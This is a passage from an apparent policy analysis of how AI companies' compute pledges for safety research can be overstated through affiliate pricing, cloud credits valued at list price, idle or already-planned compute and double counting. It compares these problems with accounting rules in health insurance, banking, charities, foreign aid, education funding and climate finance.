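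Medicare Advantage also shows that internal prices don't always keep a plan's ratio above the minimum. A plan whose ratio is below 85% has to repay the government, can't enrol new members after three years below the minimum, and can lose its contract after five. The Center for American Progress reports that eight plans have reached the three-year penalty since 2020, including four of UnitedHealthcare's. If UnitedHealth could set its ratios at will, it would presumably have kept those four plans above the minimum.

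The evidence shows that the gap is real and that at least one insurer may have used it, but there is too little evidence to tell how much money customers have lost.

Regulators have studied the problem more than they have changed the rules. CMS asked for comments on the ratio and common ownership in its proposals for 2026 Medicare Advantage contracts, and CAHPR, Arnold's research centre at Brown, replied. CMS left its reporting form for 2025 unchanged. In May 2026 it issued a rule that revises ratio reporting and rebates for certain plans that enrol underserved people with high health needs, but the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' summary, *CMS Issues Final Rule on HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters* (2026), mentions no test of affiliates' prices. According to the American Institutes for Research (2026), regulations still generally treat insurers and providers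 as separate businesses, and there is too little data on who owns what and on the prices at which the two trade.

### Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act

Bank regulators have worried about payments within a group for much longer. The US government insures bank deposits, so a bank's owner might use the bank's money to prop up a failing sister company and leave the government with the loss. Congress passed section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act in 1933 to limit how much a bank can risk on its affiliates, and added section 23B in 1987 to control the terms of transactions between them.

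Section 23A covers a bank's loans to affiliates, guarantees of their debts, and purchases of their assets or securities. These can't total more than 10% of the bank's capital for any one affiliate, or 20% for all affiliates together. The affiliate must also back each loan with collateral worth at least 100% of the loan if it puts up US government bonds, or 130% if it puts up shares.

If a bank lends to an unrelated company and some of the money ends up with the bank's affiliate, section 23A treats that part as a loan to the affiliate, so the bank can't avoid the cap by using a middleman. A company that holds at least 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank for this purpose and is therefore its affiliate, even if accountants would not combine their accounts. By the same test, Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the reorganisation of October 2025, might count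 as OpenAI's affiliate, and OpenAI's purchases of Microsoft's cloud services might count as dealings within a group.

Section 23B requires a bank to deal with affiliates on terms at least as good for the bank as in comparable deals with outsiders. If no comparable deals exist, the terms must be ones the bank would offer an outsider in good faith. Section 23B also covers payments for services, which the caps in section 23A don't cover, so a bank can rent as much computing capacity from a sister company as it needs, as long as it doesn't overpay.

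Regulators can waive the limits, and have done so under pressure. When credit became scarce in August 2007, the Federal Reserve let Citibank and Bank of America each channel up to $25 billion through their securities affiliates. The Fed reasonably wanted to get cash to borrowers quickly, but the waivers loosened the limits when affiliates were most likely to need money.

### The arm's-length price

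The price test in section 23B is a version of the arm's-length principle, which tax authorities use to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. An arm's-length price is what two unrelated parties would agree on for the same thing in the same circumstances. The best evidence of that price is a real sale between unrelated parties. If there isn't one, the authorities may add a normal profit margin to the seller's costs, or compare the seller's overall profit with that of similar independent companies.

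Even a busy market may not have a single price for a service. For a moderately complex visit to a doctor, UnitedHealthcare paid $139 on average in Arnold and Fulton's data, Cigna $116 and Aetna $86. An insurer that raised what it paid its own clinics from $86 to $139 would pay them 62% more and could still cite another large insurer that paid the same.

Setting the price is harder if the seller has no outside customers. Nobody rents out an AI company's unreleased model, and few suppliers can offer tens of thousands of the newest chips in one connected cluster for two weeks. The price then has to be based on costs, which depend on accounting choices. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000, and running it costs $0.40 an hour (both figures are invented). The total cost is $1.16 an hour if the company spreads the purchase over six years of constant use, or $1.92 if it uses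 three years. With a 20% margin, the price is $1.39 or $2.31, and an accountant could defend either.

### What these devices would mean for a compute pledge

The insurance and banking rules do not mention compute pledges, so applying them to one is an inference. The insurer's manoeuvre would work for a pledge that measures compute in dollars. If a company rents 1,000 chips from an affiliate at $2 an hour each and gives 100 of them to its safety team, the team accounts for 10% of the spending. If the affiliate then raises the price of the team's chips alone to $4.50, the team's share rises to 20%, but it gets no more compute. Raising the price of every chip equally would leave the share at 10%, so a simple defence is to require one price for identical chips, or to measure the share in operations.

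A cap on spending at affiliates would suit pledges of money. With a 20% cap, at most $20 million of a $100 million pledge could come back as sales. If each dollar of sales costs 37.5 cents to supply, as in the earlier example of a foundation's round trip, the net cost would be at least $87.5 million instead of $50 million. The cap would need the banking rule on middlemen, so that a grant counted as spending at an affiliate if the recipient had to buy the company's compute with it. The cap would make no sense for compute that a company promises to its own researchers, who will naturally use the company's machines. It might also need an exception for outside groups that test the company's models.

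A price test has the advantage of not limiting how much an affiliate can supply. The pledge could value an affiliate's compute at the lower of its cost and the lowest price an outside customer pays for something comparable. Publicly quoted rental prices would be enough to value an ordinary H100. For unreleased models and very large clusters, the company would have to choose a costing method in advance and keep to it.

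Disclosure would be cheaper, but it has to include prices. The medical loss ratio form is public and audited, but Arnold and Fulton could not have done their study with it. They needed data on what insurers pay each provider, which a separate rule made insurers publish. A company reporting on a compute pledge could list the quantity it bought from each affiliate and the price per chip-hour, next to what it paid outsiders. If it considers those prices commercially sensitive, it could show them to an auditor instead.

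If a pledge included a rebate, a company that promised 20% of a $1 billion compute budget and delivered 14% would owe $60 million. The money would have to go outside the group, perhaps to independent safety researchers. The rebate would also give the company a reason to inflate the amount it counts, just as an insurer that owes $30 million has a reason to pay its own clinics more. Adding a rebate without controlling affiliates' prices could therefore make the reported share less reliable.

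## Cloud credits and other gifts in kind

Donated computing has no sale price, so the company giving it usually decides what it is worth. In AI research, these gifts are often cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use a provider's computing services. Providers generally value them at list price, the published rate before any discount.

### How $50 million becomes $9 million

The provider adds a balance to the recipient's account, and each job the recipient runs reduces the balance at the listed rate. Large customers negotiate discounts on that rate, so a dollar of credit buys less compute than a dollar from a large customer. Credits often expire, and the recipient normally can't sell them or spend them with another provider. A team that hires late, or finds that its software runs badly on that provider's machines, may leave part of the balance unused, and the provider owes it nothing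 for that part.

Suppose a company gives safety researchers $50 million of credits. Large customers get 40% off the list price, the researchers use 60% of the credits before they expire, and supplying the compute costs the company half the discounted price. These figures are invented.

| Way of valuing the gift | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| List price | | $50m |
| Price a large customer would pay | $50m × 0.6 | $30m |
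| Compute the researchers use, at that price | $30m × 0.6 | $18m |
| Cost to the company of supplying it | $18m × 0.5 | $9m |

Credits with a list value of *L* cost the provider *L*(1 − *d*)*uc*, where *d* is the usual discount, *u* is the fraction of the credits used, and *c* is the cost of supply as a fraction of the discounted price. In this case, the cost to the company is 18% of the amount it announces.

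The real cost is higher if the company is short of chips, as with the foundation's round trip. The company then loses $18 million in sales, or up to $30 million if it kept machines free in case the researchers used their whole balance.

But the company may also gain customers. A team that has built its software around one provider's tools and stored its data there will find it expensive to move when the credits run out. If the researchers in the example go on to spend $6 million a year with the provider for three years, and half of that is profit, the company earns back its $9 million.

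### When credits are better than cash

Cash is more flexible than credits, but a research group with $1 million may not be able to rent the computing it needs. Providers tend to reserve their largest clusters for customers with long contracts, and a university can take months to approve a purchase. A provider that donates credits can also set aside machines for the recipient. For a US government programme, Microsoft offered selected researchers A100 chips with fast links that let many chips work on one job, and a chance to work with its scientists and engineers.

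The bulk discount is also a weaker objection when credits go to small laboratories, which don't get one. A laboratory that rents eight chips for a month pays close to list price, so $50,000 of credits can save it nearly $50,000. If the company in the example divided its credits among a thousand such laboratories, the credits might be worth much more than $30 million to them. But this holds only for compute the laboratories would otherwise have bought, and many would have bought far less than their credits cover.

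A donor could find out what its credits are worth to recipients by offering each one a choice between credits and a smaller amount of cash. If most recipients turn down 70 cents in cash for each dollar of credits, a dollar of credits is worth at least 70 cents to them.

### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

Nvidia's $250 million pledge, announced in October 2026, comes to $50 million of computing a year for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most will go to the wider British research community, and an unspecified part will go to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by the University of Oxford and University College London.

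Nvidia will pay for the computing through British cloud companies in its partner programme. It has yet to agree on the companies, the technical design or the commercial terms. The announcement includes no chip model, number of hours or price per chip-hour, and no explanation of what happens if researchers use less than $50 million in a year.

The amount of compute in a dollar pledge depends heavily on the price used to value it. In 2024, Nvidia valued an earlier gift of 1,000 node-months of its DGX Cloud service at $24 million, according to FedTech's *When It Comes to Integrating AI Into Agencies’ Work* (2024). A node in this service is a server that normally has eight chips, so the valuation comes to about $4.11 per chip-hour. At that price, $50 million would keep about 1,390 chips running all year. At $2, close to the market rate for an H100 in late 2024, it would keep about 2,850 running.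 Newer chips would cost more per hour and do more work.

Paying outside cloud companies has an advantage over giving credits on one's own cloud, because invoices should show what Nvidia paid. But these companies also buy Nvidia's chips. Suppose they spend 40% of the money on new Nvidia chips, and Nvidia spends 25 cents to supply each dollar's worth (both figures are invented). By the formula for a round trip, each $50 million would have a net cost of $35 million. Nothing published shows that the companies will do this, and some may already have enough chips to serve the researchers.

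### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's July 2025 launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described a fund of over £15 million and an offer of up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It did not make clear whether the £15 million included the credits.

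If the credits were part of the fund, the rest of the fund came to £10 million. Assuming the same discount and usage as in the invented example, the credits would be worth £1.8 million, making the total £11.8 million. If the credits were on top of the fund, the total would be £16.8 million. The announcement does not give an expiry date for the credits or the prices used to value them.

Anthropic also supplied compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In its guidance, the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that they might receive cash, compute credits and help from experts, in a mix it would decide case by case. By August 2026 the institute was also offering API credits, which pay for queries to a company's models.

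By June 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't break that total down into cash and credits. OpenAI describes its contribution as a $7.5 million grant. Researchers may not mind the mixture if they get what their projects need, but nobody can add up the companies' gifts without knowing how much of each is cash.

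### The US research pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024, gives academic researchers access to computing, data and AI models. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* counted 25 private partners at the start. The contributions on NSF's list are in so many different units that no one could total them:

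| Contributor | Promised contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million of Azure credits, plus access to models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for certain colleges |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate projects |
| AWS | Credits for at least 20 projects |
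| Voltage Park | One million chip-hours |

NSF specifies that Voltage Park, a cloud company, is giving hours on H100s, so anyone can value the gift without relying on the company's prices. It is worth $2 million to $3 million at the market rates of 2023 and 2024, or $4.1 million at the rate implied by Nvidia's valuation. AWS's promise, by contrast, is for 20 projects of any size.

The $6 million of Nvidia's contribution that isn't computing consists of $4.5 million for 1,000 software licences and about $1.5 million for training courses and events. Supplying an extra copy of existing software costs very little, so the licences probably cost Nvidia far less than their selling price. A spokesperson told FedTech that Nvidia expected to improve its products by learning how researchers used them.

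Microsoft announced its $20 million contribution in *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), and has since disclosed more than most contributors about what researchers can use. It lists the available chips and prefers projects that can start immediately and make full use of the larger clusters. That preference should reduce waste, but it favours teams that already have the necessary staff and software.

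Some of its credits were available only for a short time. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice from the University of Central Florida, describes awards of up to $3.5 million each for up to three projects. Applications closed on September 15, 2025, and teams had to use the credits by June 15, 2026. A team that received its credits at the start of November and spent them at a steady rate that would use them up in a year would have used about 62% by the deadline.

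Government contributions in kind can also look larger than they are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the six government-funded computing facilities in the pilot had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of this, but was due to close in October 2024, nine months into the two-year pilot. By CSET's estimates, AI projects were allocated the equivalent of about ten days of the full capacity, not counting 750,000 hours that had not yet been assigned to a particular machine.

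### Microsoft's credits for OpenAI

OpenAI received discounted computing from the start. According to court documents that GeekWire examined, AWS agreed in 2016 to provide it with $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then offered $60 million of Azure credits for $10 million if OpenAI would also "evangelize" Azure. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous, and Sam Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that condition, GeekWire reported.

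Altman called the offer a "$50 million compute donation", the difference between the $60 million list price and the $10 million OpenAI would pay. If a large customer could have got a 40% discount, the credits were worth $36 million and the gift was $26 million. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company lost $15 million on discounted computing for OpenAI, according to The American Bazaar. If that loss was on this deal, the donation cost Microsoft less than a third of the amount Altman cited.

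Microsoft hoped to benefit as well. An internal presentation predicted a "halo effect" for Azure's new AI chips and a new audience of developers. In 2017 Altman asked for far more computing, probably about $300 million at list prices, according to Sherwood News. A Microsoft executive told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google, so a recipient of credits can evidently switch providers, at least while it is small.

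Leaving Azure became harder for OpenAI in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI agreed to use no other cloud provider. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The Information reported from internal data that the 2019 deal included so many Azure credits that OpenAI brought Azure barely any revenue. In November 2023, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) cited people familiar with the 2023 agreement, who said that a significant part of the money was cloud computing and that Microsoft had wired only a fraction in cash.

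These were investments that gave Microsoft a stake in OpenAI, but credits raise the same question of value when they pay for shares. At the ratios in the invented example, $1 billion of credits would cost $300 million to supply if OpenAI used them all, though the actual terms may have been quite different. Microsoft's quarterly report of October 2025, which Deep Quarry quotes, lists $13 billion in commitments to OpenAI and $11.6 billion funded, without separating cash from credits in either total.

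Nadella also testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire. But Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. That is nearly twice the $13 billion it had committed to invest. Much of the growth in that revenue came from ChatGPT's success, but the credits helped make Azure the place where OpenAI ran its models.

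### What accountants, tax authorities and grant-makers would count

US rules give several different values for the $50 million of credits in the invented example.

| Where the gift appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| Company's announcement | $50m |
| Recipient charity's audited accounts | About $30m |
| Contribution to a federally funded project | Up to $18m |
| Contributions on the charity's tax return | Probably $0 |
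| Company's charitable tax deduction | Probably $0 |

A US charity records a gift in kind at fair value, roughly what it would fetch in an ordinary sale. If large customers pay $30 million for the same credits, $30 million is easier to defend than the list price. ASU 2020-07, a US accounting standard issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board in 2020, requires charities to show gifts in kind on a separate line from cash. For each category of gift, they must also disclose how they valued it, any donor restrictions, and whether they used or sold it. The standard covers donated services and the use of facilities as well as goods.

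ASU 2020-07 does not change how charities calculate fair value, and it applies to the charities that receive gifts, not the companies that give them. A company can therefore still announce a $50 million gift of compute without explaining how it valued the gift. A compute pledge could close this gap by requiring the company to make the same disclosures as the recipient.

Under US tax law, a donor can't take a charitable deduction for the value of its services, or for letting a charity use its property for free. A cloud provider can generally deduct its running costs as business expenses, but it would have deducted those costs anyway. A manufacturer can get a charitable deduction, however, if it gives a university new equipment for research in the physical or biological sciences. Under certain conditions, it can deduct the cost of making the equipment plus half the markup, up to twice that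 cost. For a machine that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, the deduction would be $20,000. If the manufacturer kept the machine and let the university use it for free, it would get no charitable deduction.

Under the instructions for Form 990, the annual tax return for charities, donated services and the free use of equipment do not count as contributions. Free computing time seems to fall under this rule, though a charity might argue that a credit balance is property, like a gift card. A charity can therefore report $30 million of donated computing in its audited accounts and none of it as contributions on its tax return. It explains the difference in a separate reconciliation.

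Federal grants sometimes require the recipient to cover part of a project's cost, and 2 CFR 200.306 lets the recipient count contributions in kind toward that share. The recipient must have records that verify the contribution, the project must need it, and the value of loaned equipment can't exceed a fair rental price. If a university had to contribute $1 million and offered credits with a list value of $1 million, it could count their discounted price, about $600,000. If the project used only 60% of the credits, the university could document about $360,000 and would have to find the other $640,000 or so.

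This is probably the best model for a compute pledge because it covers both price and use. It also bars the recipient from counting the same contribution toward two federal awards.

### Donated medicines at American prices

Charities have long argued about whether to value donated goods at list prices. Drug companies give them medicines for poor countries, often on condition that they don't distribute the medicines in the United States. In the early 2010s, some charities used American prices to value a deworming pill at more than $10, although buyers abroad could get it for about two cents.

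A high value for donated goods makes a charity look more efficient. Suppose a charity raises $10 million in cash, spends $6.5 million of it on aid and the rest on fundraising and administration, and also gives away donated medicines. If it values the medicines at $60 million, it can report that 95% of its spending goes to aid ($66.5 million out of $70 million). If it values the same medicines at $3 million, the share falls to 73% ($9.5 million out of $13 million).

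In 2018 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, issued cease-and-desist orders against three charities: Food for the Poor, MAP International and Catholic Medical Mission Board. He alleged that they had inflated their figures by valuing medicines at American prices when they couldn't distribute them in America, and had misled donors about how much of their donations went to aid. Food for the Poor had advertised that more than 95% of donations went to its programmes.

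The charities contested the orders, arguing that their valuations followed accounting standards. Their argument was reasonable, because a donor's restriction doesn't change the drug itself, and fair value depends on which market an accountant considers relevant. But people who gave cash presumably wanted to know how it was spent, and they couldn't learn that from a ratio made up mostly of donated pills. ASU 2020-07 now requires a charity to disclose which market it used to value a gift if the donor's restrictions prevent it from selling or using the gift there.

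Recipients of cloud credits also can't resell them. An AI company could use credits in the same way to make administration look like a smaller share of its programme. If it gave outside researchers $10 million in cash and $50 million of credits at list price, and spent $5 million on administration, it could report administration as 8% of the programme. If the credits were valued at the $9 million they cost to supply, the share would be 21%.

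### Surplus vaccines as foreign aid

Governments faced a similar problem when they donated Covid vaccines they had bought for their own citizens. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments that sets the rules for counting foreign aid, let them count surplus doses given in 2021 at $6.72 each. That figure was an estimate of the average price that COVAX, the international vaccine programme, paid for doses for poorer countries.

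Donors reported nearly 357 million surplus doses that year, which early aid figures valued at $2.3 billion. Some of the doses had cost much less than the standard price of $6.72. A Belgian minister revealed in December 2020 that the European Union was paying €1.78, or about $2.15, for a dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine. At that price, 357 million doses would have cost about $770 million. But the EU was paying €12 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, so the standard price undervalued those doses.

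A single price had practical advantages, because manufacturers kept their contracts confidential and governments could not easily have published what each dose cost them. Aid groups objected that donors had bought the vaccines for themselves and should not count leftovers as aid at any price. That objection is about whether donors gave anything extra, which is a separate question from what the doses were worth.

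In December 2021 alone, poorer countries refused more than 100 million donated Covid-19 vaccine doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire. Cloud credits can also go unused, so a provider that counts them when it issues them can claim full value for computing that nobody uses. It could instead count credits only after the recipient's jobs have run, and publish the chip-hours so that outsiders can apply their own price.

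## Compute that was already planned, idle or counted elsewhere

The aid groups' objection to counting leftover vaccines also applies to compute. A company can deliver every chip-hour it promised, value it fairly and send it outside its own group, yet add no compute for safety beyond what it was already going to supply.

### What a pledge adds

Additionality is how much more compute a company gives to a purpose because of its pledge. It equals the compute the company delivers minus the baseline, which is what it would have given to the same purpose without the pledge.

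A company that already uses 12% of its compute for safety might pledge 15%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 12%, the pledge adds three percentage points, so only a fifth of the pledged compute is additional.

Growth in total compute can make the increase look much larger. If the company's total compute doubles from 100 units to 200 while safety's share rises from 12% to 15%, its safety compute rises from 12 units to 30, and it can announce an increase of 150%. At the old share, safety compute would have reached 24 units anyway, so the pledge accounts for only 6 of the 18 extra units.

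The right baseline may be the share of compute that safety would have received without the pledge, rather than last year's share. Suppose a company gave safety 12% last year and pledges 15%. If it had already planned to go to 14%, the pledge adds one percentage point. If competition was about to push the share down to 8%, the pledge adds seven points, and even a promise to stay at 12% would have added four.

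### A baseline that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe how much compute a company would have devoted to safety without its pledge. Outsiders don't see its plans, and the company has a reason to understate how much it had already planned.

Counting only the increase over a baseline can also put companies that acted early at a disadvantage. If one company already gives safety 12% of its compute and another gives it 2%, a pledge of 15% adds three percentage points at the first and thirteen at the second. A company that expects credit only for the increase might hold back safety work in the year before it pledges.

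One common answer is to measure the increase from a fixed reference year. Anyone with the figures can check it, but the company may choose a year that makes the increase look larger. If safety usually got 12% of compute but fell to 9% during a huge training run, a later rise to 15% would count as six points when measured from that year, rather than three.

Publishing several years of figures would expose that choice and show whether the share was already rising, although a trend can't prove what would have happened without the pledge.

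A floor needs no baseline because it sets a minimum that applies whatever a company did before. With a floor of 10%, the company at 2% must add eight percentage points, and the company at 12% already complies. This is fair to the company that moved early, but it also allows that company to cut its safety share by two points.

A company could reasonably report the total share of its compute that goes to safety, along with that share's history and its increase over a reference year. Companies that started early would then get credit for their total, and readers could still see how much a pledge had added.

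### Idle and interruptible chips

Idle chips are available but have no job to run. Interruptible compute is compute that the owner can take back at any time. A company can combine the two by letting safety researchers use idle chips until someone else needs them.

A hypothetical company has 10,000 H100s, of which 7% are idle on average, the figure in Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure. It pledges 5% of its compute, or 4.38 million chip-hours a year, and supplies all of it from idle time. At $2 an hour, the pledged compute is worth about $8.8 million a year. But the company has already paid for the chips, so its main extra cost is electricity. At 1,656 watts per chip and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $580,000 a year. The extra cost is lower than that because idle chips also draw some power.

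Idle compute is additional, because nobody would otherwise have used it, but it costs the company very little. Compute for safety work that was already planned may be expensive, but the pledge adds none of it. Additionality therefore measures what a pledge achieved, and net cost measures what the company gave up for it.

Idle chips are less useful the more suddenly the company can withdraw them. If they are free only from midnight to 6 a.m., a 14-day experiment can't run continuously. Researchers can save their progress each morning and resume at night, but the 336 hours of work will then take 56 nights. A job that needs 200 linked chips also can't start when only 150 are free. These limits would affect short tests on a few chips much less.

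The company could promise not to take the chips back for two weeks at a time. It would then give up more, because it could no longer use those chips when customer demand jumped. Cloud companies already sell interruptible machines at a discount, and a company that pledges in dollars could value interruptible compute at that lower price.

### One grant in three reports

Double counting means reporting the same resource under two pledges, or as separate contributions by the giver and the receiver. If a company gives $50 million to its foundation, which grants the money to a university for safety research, all three can truthfully announce $50 million for AI safety. The announcements add up to $150 million, but the university has only $50 million to spend.

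To avoid double counting, a total should include only what reaches the final recipient, or each organisation should subtract what it received from other organisations in the count. For example, adding OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the total of over £27 million for the UK's Alignment Project fund would probably count the grant twice.

A single company can do the same with two pledges. If it promises 150 of its 1,000 chips to safety and 50 to British researchers, the promises seem to total 200. But if the British researchers work on safety, the company could count their 50 chips toward both pledges and supply only 150. That is acceptable if the company discloses the overlap when it makes the second pledge.

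### Supplement, not supplant

US education law has tried to enforce additionality for more than half a century. The federal Title I programme gives school districts extra money for schools with many poor children. If a district spends $10,000 per pupil and receives another $1,000 per pupil for its poorest schools, those schools should have $11,000 per pupil. But the district could cut its own spending there to $9,000, leaving those schools with the same $10,000 per pupil as before.

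A 1969 report found many such abuses, and in 1970 Congress required Title I money to "supplement, not supplant" state and local funds, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2016). For decades, most districts complied by showing that each item they bought with federal money was extra. Auditors presumed a violation if, for instance, a district had paid for the same thing itself the year before.

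This test often led districts to take pupils out of their normal classes for remedial lessons, whether or not that was best for the children, because a separate lesson was easy to identify as extra. The U.S. Department of Education's *Supplement Not Supplant Under Title I, Part A* (2019) quotes a 2012 think-tank report that said the rule gave districts "strong incentives to perpetuate past spending practices".

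Congress replaced the test in 2015. A district must now show that its method for dividing state and local money does not depend on whether a school receives Title I funds. In the example, the district passes if its formula gives every school $10,000 per pupil, and it no longer has to prove that any particular lesson is extra.

The new test is simpler but easier to satisfy. The department said in 2016 that in about 90% of districts, every Title I school received at least as much per pupil as the average for the district's other schools. But in hundreds of districts, Title I schools received hundreds of thousands of dollars less than other schools. The department proposed regulations to address this, then withdrew them in 2018. Brookings' *New Education Department guidance on supplement-not-supplant* warns that districts can justify almost any uneven allocation as "specialized programming".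 It says there is still value in making districts explain how they divide their money, which most had never done.

For a compute pledge, the old test would require proving that each experiment was extra. Safety researchers might then avoid working with product teams, because joint projects would be hard to classify. The newer test would be based on the company's ordinary allocation instead. Suppose every research team gets 10 chips per researcher, so a safety team of 40 people gets 400, and a pledge adds 200. If the company then cuts the safety team's ordinary rate to 6 chips per researcher, the team ends up with 440 chips, only 40 more than before the pledge. Publishing the allocation formula would reveal the cut, though the company could still claim that its product teams had special needs.

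### Maintenance of effort

A related rule for special education, "maintenance of effort", requires a district to spend at least as much on children with disabilities as it did the year before, with some exceptions. Comparing a district with its own past avoids having to guess what it would otherwise have spent. The district needs to pass only one of four tests, which use total or per-pupil spending (Lundeen, 2026, *Maintenance of Effort (MOE)*). If it falls short, it may have to repay the difference.

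States reported that nearly all districts complied, according to GAO's *Special Education* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors. But compliance doesn't show that children received better services. Officials told the auditors that the rule can discourage districts from starting pilot programmes that need only a temporary increase in spending, according to Disability Scoop's *Increased Flexibility Urged For Special Ed Funding*. Once a district spends more, it may have to keep doing so. The auditors suggested letting districts make one-time increases without raising the baseline, Education Week (2015) reports.

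A compute pledge would need a similar exception. Otherwise, a company might refuse to lend its safety team 1,000 chips for a six-month experiment, because it might then have to supply them every year. The rule would also have to require a constant share of the company's compute, because a constant number of chips becomes a smaller share as the company grows.

### The $100 billion climate goal

In climate finance, governments agreed on a number without agreeing on how to count it. In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, and they later extended the goal through 2025. They missed it in 2020 and 2021. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports totals of $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024.

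The charity Oxfam puts the real financial effort in 2024 at only $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion. Its method, which Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, describe, treats each part of the OECD's total differently:

| Finance in 2024 | OECD's count | Oxfam's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Public finance | $101.6bn | Grants count in full, loans only for the amount given away, both with deductions for weak links to climate |
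| Private finance mobilised | $30.5bn | Counts as zero |
| Export credits (the remainder) | $4.6bn | Count as zero |
| Total | $136.7bn | $32.5bn to $44.5bn |

Most of the difference comes from loans, which the OECD counts at face value. Oxfam counts a loan's grant equivalent, which is its face value minus the present value of the expected repayments. For example, a borrower might take a $100 million loan at 2% interest and repay the principal after ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, the repayments are worth about $77 million today, so the grant equivalent is about $23 million. At 6% interest, the repayments are worth about $108 million, so the grant equivalent is about −$8 million. Oxfam estimates that the non-concessional climate loans from the World Bank's main lending arm had a negative grant equivalent in 2024.

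Oxfam also reduces the value of projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Donor governments count from 30% to 100% of such a project as climate finance. Oxfam counts 30% in its low estimate and, for most of these projects, up to 50% in its high estimate.

Kowalzig and colleagues don't claim that the reported figures are wrong under the rules governments use. The OECD's inclusion of private investment fits a promise to "mobilise" money. Oxfam counts guarantees and share purchases as zero, which seems too low as a measure of effort because governments can lose money on both. But the OECD's total is a poor measure of how much governments sacrifice. In 2024 it rose by 3% because private finance grew by a third, even though public finance fell by 2.6%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

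Neither method shows whether a contribution is additional. The 1992 UN climate treaty called for "new and additional" money, but governments never agreed on a baseline. If a country moves a grant from its health budget to a climate project, the grant counts in both totals, even if the country's overall aid stays the same.

The OECD has done better at preventing double counting. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* explains that when several public institutions help to attract the same private investment, each reports only its share. Developed and developing countries both put capital into development banks, so the OECD divides the banks' lending between them. It credited developed countries with $50.5 billion of the $71.3 billion that the banks provided in 2024.

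Governments have changed that rule for their next goal, at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". All of the development banks' climate finance will count toward it, according to Kowalzig and colleagues. Counting it this way in 2024 would have added $20.8 billion and raised the total to $157.5 billion without any new money. Governments have not settled how much developed countries must provide or whether voluntary contributions from developing countries count. A UN committee will make its first assessment in 2028. There is also a wider target of $1.3 trillion a year from all sources.

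A company that replaces one compute pledge with a larger one could similarly make the increase look bigger by starting to count compute from its cloud partners. It should therefore recalculate the old pledge under the new rules, so that readers can see how much of the increase is real.

### Asking when compute was available

Most companies that claim to use 100% renewable power buy enough certificates to cover their use over a year, rather than in each hour. A factory might use 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 at night, and buy certificates for 200 megawatt-hours of daytime solar power. These cover 100% of its annual use but only 50% when matched hour by hour, because surplus solar power from the day doesn't count toward its use at night.

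The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes widely used rules for reporting emissions, proposed in October 2025 that large organisations match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power from places that could plausibly supply them. Smaller organisations could keep matching annually, and companies without hourly data could use standard estimates of when they consume power. A "legacy clause" would let existing long-term contracts keep counting, which would protect buyers who signed them under the old rules.

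The proposal met strong opposition. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Google supports stricter matching, but an adviser at the energy company Schneider Electric argues that most buyers lack the staff and data for it and may sign fewer contracts for new wind and solar power, according to pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026). The tools for hourly matching are still being developed. In November 2026, Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reported that one of five registry operators it had helped fund could handle hourly certificates, and that the other four should follow in early 2027. Registries also prevent double counting by giving each certificate a single owner.

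In July 2026 the protocol's standards board asked for further work on several approaches, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The next public draft is due in the second quarter of 2027, and Argus Media reports that the final standard should appear in late 2028. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. It will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

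Hourly matching doesn't guarantee additionality either. A company could match its night-time use with power from a dam that has run for decades. Some respondents therefore wanted only claims involving newer projects to count.

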